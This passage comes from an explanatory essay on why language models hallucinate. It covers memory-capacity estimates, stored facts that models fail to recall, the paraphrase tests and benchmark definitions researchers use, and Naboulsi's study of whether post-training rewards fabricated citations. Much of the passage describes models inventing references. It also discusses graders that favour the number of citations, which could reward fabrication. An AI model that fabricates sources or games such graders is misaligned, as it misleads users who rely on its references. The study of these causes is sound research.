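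It is unclear how limited memory is in real models. Guo and Li's small networks stored close to two bits per parameter, in line with earlier measurements. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that the total amount memorized levels off near a model's capacity, so the model memorizes less of each text as the training set grows. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that some earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained their models too briefly, and reports similar scaling whether facts are equally common or their frequencies follow a power law.

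As a rough calculation, suppose a model stores two bits per parameter and there are 100 million publications. To recognise all of them and accept only one in a million invented ones, the model needs 20 bits per publication, or a billion parameters in total. Writing references from memory takes much more, because the model has to store titles and authors. At 200 bits per reference, they would fill 10 billion parameters. A model with eight billion parameters couldn't hold them all even if it stored nothing else, while a model with a trillion would need about 1% of its capacity.

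Large models might still use too little of their memory for references. Guo and Li suggest that training prioritizes language and reasoning because they reduce the loss more. They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model by training a small add-on, which stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter. So a network can use much less than its full capacity for a given set of facts, but nobody has measured how much a large model uses for references.

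### Facts that a model stores but doesn't recall

A model can also get a fact wrong even when the fact is stored in its parameters. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may have stored the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to answer which band played its first gig there.

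By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. In the leading models, the gap between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points for storage, but often more than 25 points for recall.

Neither missing text nor a lack of memory explains these recall failures. The size of the gap depends partly on the criteria, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at one completion task, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. Wikipedia is also widely copied and central to most training corpora, so results on these facts are weak evidence about the one-off facts that the singleton bound concerns. The results do make limited capacity a less plausible explanation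 for the largest models' errors about well-documented subjects.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) separate errors in a similar way, by rephrasing the question without adding information. If the model answers any version correctly, they conclude that it has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently, and they call the error a semantic illusion. They call an error that persists in every version a confabulation. The labels become fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

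This test may count lucky guesses as knowledge. For half of a Gemma model's semantic illusions, at most 17% of 30 paraphrases got the right answer, and for a Llama model the figure was 13%. A model that made a new random guess at a stranger's birth month each time would have a 93% chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts. The test would then label its error as a failure to apply knowledge, even though the model never knew the month. For full birthdays the chance is only 8%, so the test is more reliable when there are many possible answers.

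### Ignorance or reward?

Post-training is another possible cause of invented references. If people or automated graders prefer answers with sources but don't check them, post-training may teach a model to invent them. Naboulsi's November 2026 study tried to distinguish this explanation from a simple lack of knowledge. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before querying any model.

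The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 were about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and 100 had no real source. A model that can't remember an obscure work has about as little information on it as on a work that doesn't exist. Naboulsi therefore reasoned that if ignorance causes fabrication, a model should behave similarly in both cases, and that different behaviour would suggest reward is the cause.

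The main analysis covered twelve open-weight models, which were the base version and three successive post-training stages of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Both Tülu models are built on Llama 3.1. Each model answered every question under four different prompts, which produced 43,200 answers. An automated pipeline then looked up the citations in databases and had a language model check the doubtful ones.

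For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after the last stage of post-training. The registered test of whether post-training increased fabrication more steeply for obscure works than for well-known ones found no clear difference. Each stage multiplied the odds of fabrication by 2.41 for well-known works, and the multiplier for obscure works was 1.09 times as large (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size it was designed for. When Naboulsi added three more models, which raised that chance to 83%, the ratio of the two multipliers fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01).

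The registered test doesn't directly compare obscure works with nonexistent ones. Fabrication rose more slowly for nonexistent works than for obscure ones, but Naboulsi notes that it started high for nonexistent works and had less room to rise, and doesn't count the difference as evidence of reward.

The reasoning behind the comparison is also open to question. A model with no stored information about a subject can't determine whether an obscure source exists, so a reward for citing something would lead it to fabricate a citation whether or not a real source exists. Similar behaviour in the two cases would therefore fit either explanation.

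The clearest result came from changing the prompt, as the table shows for the original twelve models.

| Estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation | Neutral prompt | Prompt that asks for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

A prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources led to fabrication in about 45% of the post-trained models' answers, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. However, post-trained models are better at following instructions. A model that responds to a request for sources by listing some, when it can't reproduce real ones, will fabricate them even if training never rewarded fabrication.

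An answer without citations counts as free of fabrication, and only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained any citation, compared with 76% for the finished version. The low figures for base models therefore don't show that they know more or are more careful. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model that Naboulsi added later, fabricated in 48% of its answers to the neutral prompt and 72% when asked for citations.

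Most of the increase had occurred by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers. That stage uses no explicit reward, which suggests that models largely learn to supply sources by imitation. But a simple grader that scored only surface features of citations rated the finished OLMo 2 model's answers above the base model's in 86% of pairs. This advantage nearly disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward for the number of sources would therefore favour the models that fabricate more, but the study doesn't show that anyone trained these models with such a reward.

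Naboulsi also used a classifier to look for signs of fabrication in the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B, one of the models. On questions it hadn't seen, the classifier gave a fabricated citation a higher fabrication score than a real one 89% of the time. The activations therefore correlate with fabrication, but Naboulsi stresses that this doesn't show the model knows a citation is fake.

The absolute rates are uncertain. On a sample that only Naboulsi labelled, by hand, the pipeline caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of those it flagged were fabricated. Without a correction that Naboulsi made after registration, the 73.7% in the table would be 57.2%, but the contrast between base and post-trained models would remain. Naboulsi concludes that reward may cause fabricated citations, but that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

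None of this tests the singleton bound. Each of the obscure works had at least two citations, so many probably appear more than once in the training text, but the study didn't count their mentions.

### Where theory and practice differ

Even with all three measurements, a researcher would have to account for several differences between the theorems and real use. The best known is post-training, which changes a model's calibration and adds new text with its own one-off facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues call for research on how the singleton rate changes between training stages and whether later training overwrites the effects of earlier one-off facts.

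Users' questions also differ from the training text. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the source concern people missing from the corpus, but 60% of users' questions do. A model that always guesses will then get about 60% of the answers wrong. The singleton rate would be about 20%, so the bound would seem to explain only a third of these errors, although almost all of them have the cause the theorem describes. Benchmarks have the same problem if they favour rare facts.

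Some prompts have no true answer, such as Kalai and Vempala's example, "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...". The training text in their analysis contains only facts, so it includes no examples of such prompts, and the bound doesn't predict how often a model will make up an answer to one.

A model that matches its training text will repeat some of the falsehoods in it, and the bounds don't count these errors. Mistakes in the text can also distort the singleton rate. If one web page misprints Einstein's birthday, the false date occurs only once, so the 2024 theorem's count rises even though no fact is missing. Kalai and colleagues' count in the 2025 theorem is less sensitive to this, because it depends on how often the text answers the question about Einstein's birthday, and the text does so many times. Copied pages can lower the singleton rate by making a one-off fact appear more than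 once.

### What benchmarks count

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three said hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

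The hallucination rate also depends on the denominator. In the SimpleQA test without extra instructions, GPT-5-mini's wrong answers made up 21% of all questions, 57% of the answers it gave, and 25% of the questions it didn't get right. The error rate in the 2025 theorem corresponds to the first figure. Yona and colleagues would not count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model presented it as uncertain, but the theorem counts it as an error.

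The 2024 theorem concerns text that a model generates freely, but most benchmarks ask questions. Miao and Kearns measured both free generation and prompted completion in their fine-tuned models. They warn that a model may complete prompted facts accurately and still hallucinate often when it writes freely, or the reverse. A benchmark score is therefore a poor substitute for the hallucination rate that the theorem bounds.

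### Sorting errors by cause

Nobody can yet say what percentage of real hallucinations each cause produces. The table lists the most plausible causes of the main kinds of error.

| Error | Result that accounts for it | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A base model gives a wrong birthday for a person missing from its training text | Singleton bound | Proved under the theorem's assumptions, but its share of real errors is unmeasured |
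| A chatbot makes the same error after post-training | Singleton bound, for the missing knowledge but not for answering anyway | Inferred |
| A model can't represent the rule, as may happen with letter counting | Classification reduction | Proved for trigram models, inferred for modern ones |
| The answer takes too much computation, as with decryption | Classification reduction | Proved, if the encryption is secure |
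| A model with too little memory accepts falsehoods about random facts | Neither gives a useful bound | Measured in small networks and one fine-tuned model, inferred for large ones |
| A model has stored a fact but doesn't recall it | Neither | Measured by behaviour, on Wikipedia facts |
| A model invents a reference | Probably neither | Effects of prompts measured, cause inferred |
| A model repeats a falsehood from its training text | Neither, because both assume true text | Inferred |
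| A model misreports a document it has been given | Neither | Inferred |

Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for the error in the last row, because a model can in principle check its summary against the document and discard any version that contains a mistake. They note that OpenAI reported a larger reduction in such errors than in errors about the wider world.

The causes also overlap, because the fewer times a fact appears in the training text, the more likely a model is to miss it, forget it or fail to recall it. If models turned out to make more errors about types of fact with higher singleton rates in a real corpus, all three causes could contribute, and the singleton bound would explain only the errors about facts that never appear in the text.
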